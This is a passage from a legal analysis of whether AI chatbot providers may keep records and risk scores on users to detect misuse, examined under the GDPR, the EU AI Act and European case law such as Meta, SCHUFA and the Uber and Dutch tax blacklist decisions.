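Detecting hacking campaigns that are split across sessions requires memory between those sessions, probably for days or weeks at first. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. An attacker with a model like that may not need months, so getting evidence quickly matters more than keeping a long archive. OpenAI's usual seven-day limit for repeated high-risk requests through the API suits this better than a record kept for years. Threats of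 violence and signs of a crisis also call for some memory between conversations, but OpenAI has not published evidence showing how much.

The best argument for keeping records for months is that some weapons projects move slowly. The experiments counted prompts and sessions rather than days, so none of them measured how detection changes as records age. They therefore do not support any particular retention period, such as the seven years for which Anthropic may keep classifier scores.

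To estimate roughly what a longer retention period could add, suppose that the collector triggers a flag at random once every three months on average. If the provider deletes each flag after 30 days, there is a 28% chance that the next one arrives before the first is deleted, so that someone could connect the two. Keeping flags for six months raises this to 86%, and a year raises it to 98%, so the remaining six years of a seven-year period would add at most two percentage points. A more patient collector, flagged once a year on average, would have a 63% chance of a second flag within one year and an 86% chance within two. A biologist who triggers a flag every month would meet a two-flag rule long before either collector, whichever period the provider chose.

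## Which legal ground allows safety profiling?

In the EU, a provider may keep records to catch misusers only if one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR applies: consent, a contract with the user, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. The provider has to choose a ground for each purpose before it starts processing the data, tell users which one it chose, and be able to prove that it applies.

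*Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in July 2023, is the leading case on how these grounds apply to online services. Meta collected data about Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked it to their Facebook accounts. Germany's competition authority intervened, and a German court asked the CJEU whether any of the grounds could justify the practice. The hypothetical provider has an easier case in one respect, because it mostly uses what people type into its own chatbot. But it must pass the same tests, and the CJEU interprets every ground other than consent narrowly.

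### Consent and contract

Consent must be freely given, so users must be able to refuse or withdraw it without detriment. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that users must be able to refuse data processing that is not necessary for the contract and still get an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. The invented provider would therefore have to offer an unmonitored chatbot, and the collector would choose it. Even if he had agreed to monitoring, he could withdraw his consent as soon as his questions became more dangerous.

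The ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?* also concludes that consent rarely works for safety profiling, because services are unlikely to offer users a real choice. The exception is data that a service can lawfully take from someone's device only with consent, so a provider that fingerprints devices to recognise banned users might need it. Canadian law relies much more on consent. In an older version of its privacy policy, Anthropic asked Canadian users to consent to the whole policy, while it relied on other grounds in Europe.

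The CJEU allows the contract ground only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the main thing the contract promises the user. Forbidding misuse or mentioning the processing in the provider's terms does not by itself make it indispensable. A chatbot can answer the biologist's question about a toxin without a risk score, as it does for a new user with no history. The contract ground might fit a special access programme better, if the biologist asks for fewer restrictions in exchange for identity checks.

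A ride-hailing company relied on contract as its legal ground for processing the ratings that drivers give passengers. The Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate (2025) treated a passenger's average rating as personal data. Like a risk score, this rating follows the account from one ride to the next. The company had to switch to legitimate interests. Switching is risky, according to *One-stop-shop Case Digest Legitimate interest*, McIntyre's (2026) review of cross-border decisions for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Most regulators in those decisions did not let a company change its ground retroactively, but Estonia's did and let the company keep its existing ratings.

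### Emergencies and public tasks

The vital interests ground covers processing that is necessary to protect someone's life. If a user writes that he will attack a named person tonight, the provider may be able to rely on this ground to look for his earlier threats. But the CJEU held that a commercial operator cannot use it "in a purely abstract and preventive manner", so it does not cover scoring 10 million people in case one of them is dangerous.

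The public task ground is for bodies to which the law gives official authority or a specific task in the public interest. The court thought it unlikely that Meta had such a task. An ordinary chatbot company would also have difficulty showing that it had one.

### Do AI safety laws require user monitoring?

A legal obligation would be the most convenient ground for the provider, because it would not have to weigh its interests against the user's and the user would have no right to object. However, the CJEU requires an obligation under EU or member state law, and the processing must be strictly necessary to comply with it. The CJEU told the German court to check whether Meta had a duty to collect and store data in advance to answer requests from the authorities. A duty to hand over data it already had would apparently not be enough.

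Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the obvious candidate for a legal ground, does not mention records about individual users. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider can mitigate risks by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or restricting access to it.

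The Act's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, gives more specific examples of safety measures, including monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. But a provider can filter every message without keeping a profile of its sender.

The provider could still argue that the Act requires profiles indirectly. If its tests showed that only memory across conversations could reduce the risk of hacking campaigns split into separate chats to an acceptable level, the duty to mitigate that risk would leave it little choice but to profile users. In the ICO's view, the UK's Online Safety Act likewise does not have to require profiling specifically, as long as the service profiles people to comply with an identifiable duty and the profiling is necessary and proportionate.

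This argument is weaker under the EU's GDPR. According to its preamble, a law that serves as a legal ground should be clear and precise, so that people can foresee how it will affect them. The biologist could hardly foresee from a duty to mitigate systemic risks that a company would keep a file on her questions. Unless legislators or the courts make it more specific, the duty in Article 55 looks like a reason to monitor use of the model rather than an obligation to profile users.

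California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. SB 53 also requires them to follow their own frameworks, so a company whose framework promises to monitor accounts may have a duty in California to do so. That duty would not be a legal obligation under Article 6, which recognises only EU and member state law. It might help the company rely on legitimate interests, since the company has an interest in avoiding penalties outside the EU.

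### An interest of the provider's own

The remaining ground is legitimate interests, which Anthropic cited in its older policy for detecting and preventing misuse. To rely on it, the provider must pursue a legitimate interest of its own or of a third party and need the data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest.

The first condition is usually easy to meet. The EDPB's *Legitimate interest* (2024) mentions fraud prevention, safety and security as situations where the ground can apply, and the CJEU accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in network security. But the court did not accept Meta's interest in sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime, because that was unrelated to Meta's business.

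The provider therefore has to describe its interest carefully. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024) give the example of a neighbourhood watch group that installs cameras "for the greater good of society", which the EDPB considers too vague. An aim to "make AI safe for humanity" would have the same problem. The provider would do better to say that it wants to stop people from using its own model to build biological weapons or break into computers, in breach of its terms. The ICO accepts that detecting harmful behaviour in line with a service's terms can be a legitimate interest.

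In its response to the EDPB's consultation, the insurer AIG objected that the guidelines separate fraud prevention from criminal offences artificially and are stricter than the ICO about wider public interests. The objection also applies to AI misuse, because someone who asks a chatbot to write ransomware breaks the provider's terms and prepares a crime with the same message. According to McIntyre, the Bavarian regulator would not let Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to verify their identity, rely on the interests of internet users in general. But it accepted that a public interest can add weight when it overlaps with a specific interest of the company or a third party. A provider could therefore get round the problem by including pandemic prevention in the balancing test, as long as it also had an overlapping interest of its own.

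The interest must also be real and present rather than speculative. The provider can point to the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but for biological weapons it would have to rely more on tests and expert assessments. Such evidence could still be enough, because in a 2019 case about security cameras in an apartment building, the CJEU did not require residents to have already suffered harm before they could protect themselves.

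The EDPB published its guidelines for consultation in October 2024. In May 2026, its *Legal basis* page listed the consultation as closed but showed no final version.

### Could the provider manage with less?

The CJEU treats processing as necessary only if the company could not reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less, and only if it uses no more data than it needs. Meta's data collection did not automatically pass this test because it served security. The German court had to check whether Meta really needed data from outside Facebook to keep Facebook secure.

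The words "just as effectively" favor the provider, because judging each session separately is less intrusive than keeping a history but missed far more attacks in Isak and Dressman's experiment. This result supports keeping some history between sessions, but not all of it, since the detector that looked across sessions needed only 20 messages for its final judgment.

In the ICO's example, a video game company wants to find automated accounts that send phishing scams. It considers relying on reports from players but concludes that it needs a profiling tool, because reports are less accurate and come later than the tool's results. The tool uses friend requests, gameplay and whether other players have blocked the account. Reports are even less useful to an AI provider, because usually nobody else sees a user's conversation with a chatbot.

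Regulators have also rejected security measures when a simpler one would work. McIntyre describes a company that required customers' phone numbers partly so that it could ask them about suspected fraud. The Berlin regulator found this unnecessary because the company could email customers and block the suspicious transaction. Similarly, if an AI provider can reliably refuse openly harmful requests, it has an alternative to profiling the people who send them.

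The Worldcoin decision is closer to safety profiling. Worldcoin wanted to keep iris codes after users closed their accounts, so that people banned from connected services could not return under a new identity. The regulator accepted that online services may want to exclude some people permanently. But keeping every former user's code put them all "under general suspicion" when Worldcoin could have checked which ones had been banned. By the same reasoning, the invented provider may keep what it needs to recognise banned users, but enforcing bans doesn't justify keeping a file on every user.

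A provider could limit the profiling by starting a file only after the classifier flags an account. In the earlier example, 99.9% of users would then have no file after one period. But a method like Liao and colleagues' needs everyone's harmless-looking questions. The provider would have to show that keeping these questions helps it find dangerous users whom a file started at the first flag would miss, and that a shorter history would not work nearly as well.

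### The case for safety profiling

If the provider shows that it needs a score, it must still weigh its interest against its users' interests. It must consider what the data reveal, how the score could affect users and whether they would reasonably expect it. According to the EDPB, this balancing is meant to prevent disproportionate impact, not every impact.

The provider's best argument is that regulators have already let companies process personal data to prevent lesser harms. McIntyre found that they gave companies considerable latitude to prevent fraud. A music streaming service and a stock photography website could keep identifiers of former trial users to prevent them from getting a second free trial. An auction site could scan all its visitors' computers for signs that someone else was controlling them, even though the regulator thought ordinary users would not expect it. The interest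 in preventing a mass killing should justify at least as much record-keeping as the interest in preventing a second free trial.

Most users would also not notice the monitoring. Software would process their messages, which it has to do anyway to answer them, and a person would see them only if something triggered a review. Users would be more likely to expect the monitoring if the provider explained it clearly.

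A case about rented electric scooters supports a cautious version of this argument. The scooters recorded each rider's weight, and the company sent a warning when the weight exceeded 1.4 times the user's median on earlier trips, which suggested that two people were riding. The Estonian regulator accepted this partly because the company only warned the user and did not stop the scooter. By this reasoning, a misuse profile that leads to a warning or a human review is easier to defend than one that leads straight to a ban.

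### The case against it

A chat history can reveal far more than a scooter rider's weight. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, debts and fears, and a provider looking for patterns that emerge slowly has to analyse those conversations along with the dangerous ones. The CJEU counted it against Meta that its processing covered potentially unlimited data and could make users feel continuously monitored in their private lives. Users who feel watched may stop asking legitimate questions, and the biologist has more reason than most to stop.

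The National Law Review reports that the EDPB similarly warns that some security measures involve extensive analysis of the content of communications, which affects the balance of interests. According to heise online's *EU data protection experts*, the board considers intrusive profiling across several websites, devices or services unlikely to pass the balancing test. That remark concerned advertising, a much weaker interest than preventing violence, and a provider that profiles users only within its own chatbot tracks them less. The remark would be more relevant if several AI companies combined their records.

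The benefit is also less certain than in the free-trial case. A streaming service that keeps a card number in scrambled form can recognise the same card fairly reliably. The invented provider's classifier mostly flags innocent people, and the collector can get round a record tied to one account. Multiplying a small chance of preventing a catastrophe by the enormous harm it would cause could justify almost any surveillance, so the provider needs evidence that its profiles reduce the risk.

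French regulators rejected a comparable argument about theft. According to McIntyre, a car rental company recorded its cars' locations every 500 metres and kept the data for up to three years after the customer's last activity. Preventing theft was a legitimate interest, but the company collected and kept more data about all its customers than that purpose justified. The provider also can't rely on other AI companies' profiling alone to show that users expect it. The Belgian regulator rejected a similar argument from a social network that uploaded its users' contacts.

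### Where the balance probably falls

None of the decisions that McIntyre describes concerned an AI provider that scored its users for misuse, so any prediction is uncertain. It would probably be lawful to keep a short-lived file that is opened after a flag, records when a reviewer clears the user, and leads first to a review or a warning. A permanent score for every account, based on everything the user has ever typed, would probably be unlawful. Detectors that need to store harmless-looking questions for a few weeks are harder to judge. They have the best experimental results, but using them means treating every user as a possible suspect.

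Safeguards can change the outcome. The ride-hailing company explained the ratings to passengers, let them challenge a rating and ask for a human review of a suspension, restricted which employees could see the ratings, and limited how long drivers could see them. The Estonian regulator then accepted legitimate interests as the ground. A second-hand clothing marketplace in Lithuania, by contrast, made some users' posts less visible without telling them. The Lithuanian regulator accepted the marketplace's interest in security but found the secret restriction unnecessary and disproportionate. An AI provider that secretly made its model less helpful to high-risk accounts could face the same objection.

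The provider should write this assessment down before it starts profiling, because regulators almost always rejected this legal ground when a company had not done so. The ICO allows the provider's impact assessment to serve as the written record.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a separate legal ground for "recognised legitimate interests", which include detecting, investigating and preventing crime. A provider that relies on it must show that the processing is necessary, but does not have to weigh its interest against the user's. The ground would not cover every breach of a provider's terms, since many breaches are not crimes. The ICO's profiling guidance still lists only the six older grounds.

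### Reusing chats to catch misusers and train detectors

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, profiling needs its own legal ground even if the provider already stores most conversations so that users can return to them, and profiling adds only a search. When the biologist asks about a toxin, the provider needs her message to answer it, and the contract ground covers that. If it then searches her old messages for signs of misuse, it is using them for another purpose and, as the EDPB points out, needs a valid ground for that purpose too.

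If the provider told the biologist about misuse detection when it collected her messages, detection was one of its original purposes. If it added detection later, it must usually check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Under Article 6(4), it must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Preventing misuse of a chatbot is closely linked to running it, which favours compatibility. The possible consequences weigh against it, because the biologist could now lose her account over an old question. Once she deletes the conversation, the provider can no longer justify keeping the text as a convenience to her, so misuse prevention alone must justify the storage.

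Providers can also use flagged messages to train a detector. This can help people like the biologist, because a classifier that learns from her wrongly flagged messages may stop flagging them. The provider could reasonably present this as part of misuse prevention. Training a general-purpose model on the same messages is harder to justify. The CJEU accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when a company processed data on Meta's scale and users did not expect it. Anthropic's older policy covered both uses of flagged conversations, although training a detector is more closely connected with safety.

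The provider would also have to explain why it needs real conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues improved their classifier with simulated attacks, without using anyone's private chats. Simulated biologists may be a poor substitute for real ones, but the provider can test this. It can train one detector on simulated messages and another on real ones, then compare how often each wrongly flags legitimate researchers. If the two do equally well, the provider has no good reason to keep the biologist's messages for training.

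## What if a profile reveals health, beliefs or suspected crimes?

A company can rely on a legitimate interest to record that an account repeatedly asked about toxins, but it needs more than that to record that the user is suicidal, supports a jihadist group or is planning a murder. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and Article 10 lets private companies process criminal offence data only where a law authorises it. The ICO says a company that profiles people with such data must meet these conditions as well as having an ordinary legal ground, such as legitimate interest.

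The special categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A provider can hardly avoid recording such data if it looks for suicidal users or terrorists, though it may seldom need to if it looks for malware.

### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

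In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), better known as *OT*, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the declarant's spouse or partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

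Under Article 9, data get the same protection whether they state a sensitive fact or let someone work it out by comparison or deduction. The article refers to data "revealing" beliefs but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which could mean that health data must be about health directly. The court rejected this distinction because it would weaken the protection of people's private lives.

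*OT* involved publication on the internet and a fairly safe deduction, but other judgments make it hard to argue that the ruling does not cover an internal guess by a company's software. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

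If these judgments are read literally, nearly every long chat history is special category data, because most people eventually mention an illness, a church or a partner. The CJEU has been more lenient with search engines, which index sensitive pages without looking for them. In *GC and Others* (2019), it expected a search engine to check such a page only after someone asked to have it removed from the results. An AI provider could argue that it, too, only receives whatever users type. That argument might work for stored chats, but not for a tool that searches them for suicidal users.

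The ICO takes a narrower view. A sensitive fact stated outright in a message counts as special category data even if the company comes across it by accident. An inferred fact counts only if the company intends to make the inference or to treat people differently because of it. For example, a moderator might be able to guess a user's religion from their posts, but if the moderator isn't trying to do so and the tool isn't designed to, the company is probably not processing special category data. UK courts may take *OT* into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the Brexit transition period.

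### A self-harm flag and an extremism flag

Suppose a teacher tells the invented provider's chatbot that he has stopped taking his antidepressants and thinks about killing himself. His message states facts about his health, so it is special category data in both the EU and the UK. A flag marked "suicide risk" adds a conclusion about his state of mind. The provider uses the tool to draw this conclusion on purpose and treats him differently because of it, for instance by showing him a helpline number, so the flag meets both the ICO's test and the CJEU's. It would meet both even if he were a novelist writing a character's lines, because a wrong inference also counts. OpenAI's safety summaries about users at risk of suicide probably fall under Article 9 for the same reasons.

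The two approaches can differ over extremism. Suppose a doctoral student pastes in jihadist recruitment leaflets and asks for a translation. If the provider labels her "Islamist extremism", the label attributes a belief to her, and both tests are met. If the provider instead uses a classifier that looks only for plans to hurt people, whatever the cause, and labels them "attack planning", the ICO's test probably isn't met, even if a reviewer who opens the file could guess her religion. In the EU, the flag and the leaflets stored with it may still allow someone to deduce a belief, rightly or wrongly, which is probably enough to meet the EU test.

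In the EU, it is still worthwhile to label a profile by the user's conduct rather than their beliefs. This keeps beliefs out of the label that reviewers see first, and the provider can stop an attack without knowing what the attacker believes.

### Which exceptions could a provider use?

Explicit consent is as easy to refuse or withdraw as ordinary consent, but it could work for a support feature that the teacher chooses to switch on. The exception for vital interests is narrower than the corresponding ground in Article 6 because it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Someone typing a threat usually can consent, but the exception might cover a user who says he has taken an overdose and then stops replying.

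Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public, which excludes private chats. The exception for legal claims may let the provider keep evidence about a user who is contesting a ban, but it does not cover searching everyone's conversations for such users.

The remaining exception is substantial public interest. A provider can rely on it, for example to prevent a massacre, only if an EU or national law allows it, and that law must be proportionate to its aim and contain specific safeguards. The UK has such a law, the Data Protection Act 2018. PPC Land's *ICO publishes guidance on profiling tools for online safety compliance* identifies the Act's public interest conditions as the most relevant for trust and safety work. These include preventing or detecting unlawful acts and protecting children and people at risk. The EU has no general equivalent for AI providers, so providers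 there depend on national law.

In parts of the EU, a provider may therefore find it harder to justify a note that could help a suicidal teacher than a note that someone sends spam.

### When does suspicion become criminal offence data?

Article 10 covers data relating to criminal convictions and offences. Unlike Article 9, it has no list of exceptions, and the user's consent is not enough unless a law says it is. A private company can process this data only if EU or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards.

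The GDPR does not say whether a suspicion counts as criminal offence data. The ICO says that it can, as can an allegation, and the UK's Data Protection Act expressly covers the "alleged commission of offences". In *GC and Others*, the CJEU held that information about an investigation or trial counts even if nobody showed that the person committed the offence. It is less clear whether a private company's suspicion counts when the police do not know about the case.

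The provider could record its suspicion of the collector in several ways. "Seven weapons-related flags" describes how the provider's rules applied to his messages, and breaking a company's rules is not in itself an offence. A risk score of 0.7 is a prediction and does not specify a crime. But by writing "likely preparing an attack", the provider would accuse him of committing a crime now, because preparing a terrorist attack is already a crime in many countries. The word "likely" changes little, since every suspicion is about what is likely. Regulators could also treat a neutral label such as "category 4" as the same accusation if the provider's manual defines category 4 as terrorism.

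### National rules on private blacklists

National laws differ in what they let a company record about suspected offenders:

- In the UK, a company may process such data if this is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. This fits misuse monitoring well.
- Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows processing that is necessary to prevent injury to someone or damage to property. This could matter a great deal in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European users through Irish companies.
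- The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets a company protect its own interests against offences that someone has committed, or is expected to commit, against the company or its staff. A shop can use this rule to keep a list of shoplifters. An AI provider could use it against someone who tries to hack its servers, but the collector's victims would be strangers. The provider might instead rely on a rule for companies that are deciding whether to supply a service to someone.
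- French law mainly lets private organisations process offence data to bring or pursue legal proceedings, for example as victims. A company that only wants to prevent future harm to others has a weaker case.

The rules are stricter when a company shares its blacklist with others. A Dutch company generally needs the regulator's permission to keep criminal data for companies outside its own group, and Dutch courts require more than a reasonable suspicion before a bank may enter a customer in the banks' shared fraud register. France requires an impact assessment for shared lists of contract breaches that could lead to someone's exclusion.

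A company also cannot simply say that it keeps the data for the police. Clearview AI, which sells a facial recognition database, made a similar argument before the Dutch regulator fined it more than €30 million in 2024. The regulator held that fighting crime was not a legitimate interest of a third party, according to another part of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series.

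### The Dutch tax authority's fraud list

The Dutch tax administration kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. Staff used it in assessing tax returns and registering requests for information, as van Aar and van der Bruggen explain in *Dutch tax administration receives record €3.7 million*. The Dutch data protection authority investigated after the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed the blacklist.

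The list held information on more than 270,000 people, including minors, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Some entries contained data about health, citizenship or crime. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous report from an angry neighbour or a jealous ex could be enough to put someone on the list, and people could never get off it. Many employees had access. ComplyCloud's *Tax administration fined for fraud blacklist* reports that the administration told staff to use ethnic heritage, such as Turkish or Moroccan, when selecting people for further investigation.

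JURIST's *Netherlands data protection watchdog finds tax authority violated GDPR* (2021) reports that people on the Dutch tax administration's list faced intense supervision, and that the information about them was often wrong, out of date or unrelated to fraud. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) quotes Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the data protection regulator, who said the administration had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters, "with dire consequences". The administration had already received a separate fine of €2.75 million for discriminatory practices in its pursuit of childcare benefit fraud.

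The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) fined the finance minister, as controller, €3.7 million for processing personal data in the Tax Administration's fraud blacklist between November 2013 and February 2020. Incorrect and obsolete information accounted for €750,000, poor security for €500,000 and excessive storage for €250,000. The remaining €2.2 million covered the other breaches listed in the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The administration had no legal basis for the list, had not properly defined its purpose, and had failed to involve its data protection officer in the impact assessment, as the GDPR requires.

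After the fine, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, held that one man could go to court to challenge a letter from the finance ministry. The letter had told him that he was not eligible for compensation for his registration.

A tax authority has powers that no chatbot company has, and it needs a basis in public law for its actions, so the case is not a direct precedent for AI providers. But an AI provider could easily build a similar list. If its classifier wrongly flags 10,000 different people a year and nobody removes them, the list will contain 60,000 innocent people, including the biologist, after six years.

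### Is a misuse score illegal social scoring?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and certain predictions of crime. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain both bans in detail. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). When the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examined the social scoring ban, no authority had announced any enforcement of it.

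The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the resulting score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

A misuse score fits much of this description. Under the guidelines, a number between 0 and 1 counts as a score, the way someone uses a service counts as social behaviour, and singling someone out for extra checks counts as unfavourable treatment. The ban still applies when a human is involved if the score plays a large enough part in the outcome. A misuse score is therefore lawful only if it uses relevant data and its consequences are proportionate.

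The guidelines give the example of online platforms, which may profile users for safety reasons if the data are relevant and any harm to the user is proportionate to the misbehaviour. A chatbot is not obviously an online platform, but the same reasoning should apply when an AI provider counts a user's requests for weapons instructions and uses that score to refer the account to a reviewer.

The provider would come closer to the ban if the score also drew on the user's divorce, debts or depression. The ban refers to social contexts, not to where a company stores the data. Someone who asks for advice about a divorce is not doing so in the context of weapons research, although the provider could argue that the user mentioned everything in the same chatbot. Passing the score to an insurer or employer would also bring the provider closer to the ban, and so could permanently barring a user for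 a trivial breach.

Genicot argues in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) that the same score can be lawful in one use and prohibited in another, and that courts should read the ban broadly. The guidelines largely support the first point, but they are not fully independent evidence for it, because he shared a draft with the Commission's team and notes that some of his statements reappear in the guidelines.

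### Is it illegal crime prediction?

The AI Act also bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. According to the guidelines, people should be judged on their actual behaviour rather than on what software predicts from their traits.

The ban can apply to a private company that exercises police powers, makes predictions at the request of the police, or has a legal duty to screen customers for specific crimes, as banks do for money laundering. It does not apply to a company that profiles customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests, if any link to crime is a "purely accidental and secondary circumstance".

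That exemption suits a company looking for spam better than one looking for bioweapons, because the risk of a serious crime is the main reason for a bioweapons score and not incidental to it. The provider can say that it predicts breaches of its own rules, but if the rule is "do not build weapons", predicting a breach is little different from predicting a crime.

Even if the ban can apply to the provider, a score may support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. An explicit request for help with an attack is such a fact, while the user's age, language and working hours are not. The collector is a harder case because his messages are verifiable but individually look harmless, and only the software's inference connects them to a crime. The detectors that work best against people like him are therefore more likely to fall under the ban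 than a simple filter for openly dangerous requests.

| What the score uses | What the provider does | Social scoring | Crime prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requests for weapons instructions | Sends the account to a reviewer | Clearly outside | Clearly outside |
| Malware requests across several sessions | Suspends the account after review | Outside if the suspension is proportionate | Probably outside |
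| Harmless-looking questions that software links to an attack | Bans the user without review | Close, because the evidence may not justify a ban | Close |
| Debts, divorce and nationality | Restricts or bans the user | Very close, and probably prohibited | Probably prohibited if done for the police, otherwise uncertain |

Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise mistakes. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers, the CJEU required reviewers to use objective criteria so that they could identify false alarms and avoid discrimination. Official risk tools can be unreliable. The European Commission cites OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, as an example of the opportunities such systems offer. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch justice ministry has since told the service to adjust the tool or stop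 using it, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases.

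## When does a risk score become a restricted automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that change a person's legal position or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. A provider may take such a decision only if it is necessary for its contract with the user, a law authorises it, or the user explicitly consents to it.

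*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction on solely automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying only on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. An EU directive turned this into a more general right in 1995.

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. The Article 29 Working Party interpreted this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, and the CJEU agreed in 2023. A provider must therefore qualify for an exception before its software bans anyone automatically.

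### Is a score already a decision?

The CJEU reads "decision" broadly. A ban is clearly a decision, and so is moving an account to a stricter tier in which the model refuses more requests, even if nobody tells the user. Refusing a single answer probably counts too, though it will rarely affect anyone enough to fall under Article 22. A score looks more like preparation for a decision, since nothing happens to the user when it rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

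The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023 makes this less certain. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA described its method only in outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the applicant's score was poor.

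The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Article 22 would not have covered SCHUFA, because it had not refused the loan, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

An AI provider could be in SCHUFA's position when it warns a business customer about a user. Suppose OpenAI tells the laboratory software company that a user's requests look dangerous, and the company closes the user's account without being able to check why. OpenAI's warning would then play much the same role as the credit score, and a court could treat it as the decision. This is an inference from the court's reasoning, since the SCHUFA judgment concerned credit and no court has yet applied it to a misuse warning.

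When a score goes to the provider's own reviewer, one company calculates the score, takes the decision and is responsible for both, unlike in SCHUFA. That ruling therefore does not automatically make such a score a decision, but it is still useful to ask how heavily the reviewer relies on it. If she sees only "0.94, recommended action: ban" and clicks to approve, she relies heavily on the score, as the banks did. If she reads the conversations and often disagrees with the software, the score only determines which cases she reviews first.

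In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on scores that a company both calculated and used itself. Ola, a ride-hailing company, calculated a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for each driver and used them in allocating work. The court counted these among Ola's automated decisions and ordered the company to explain them. By that reasoning, a misuse score that automatically changes how the model treats an account could fall under Article 22 before anyone considers a ban, provided the change affects the user enough.

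### Drivers who lost their accounts

On the same day, the Amsterdam court ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. The drivers had no chance to give their side before Uber decided, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. On the evidence, the court considered the human contribution little more than symbolic.

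The company therefore has to prove that the review was real, and showing that it has a team of reviewers is not enough. An AI provider may find this difficult if its only evidence is a log showing that an employee pressed "confirm".

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined two Uber companies €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by its French counterpart, CNIL. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million for other breaches raised in the same complaint.

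The authority objected to how Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. It found no human intervention in these decisions. It considered their effect significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money through Uber.

The fraud cases resemble misuse monitoring quite closely. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems looked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. The software had to infer intent from behaviour that can be innocent, such as a detour to avoid a closed road. A classifier that reads the biologist's questions has the same problem.

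Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it did not permanently deactivate the suspended accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's findings about low ratings. Uber said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out suspended drivers and the other years in a case that covered 2018 to 2022, so it is a poor measure of how many people the software affected.

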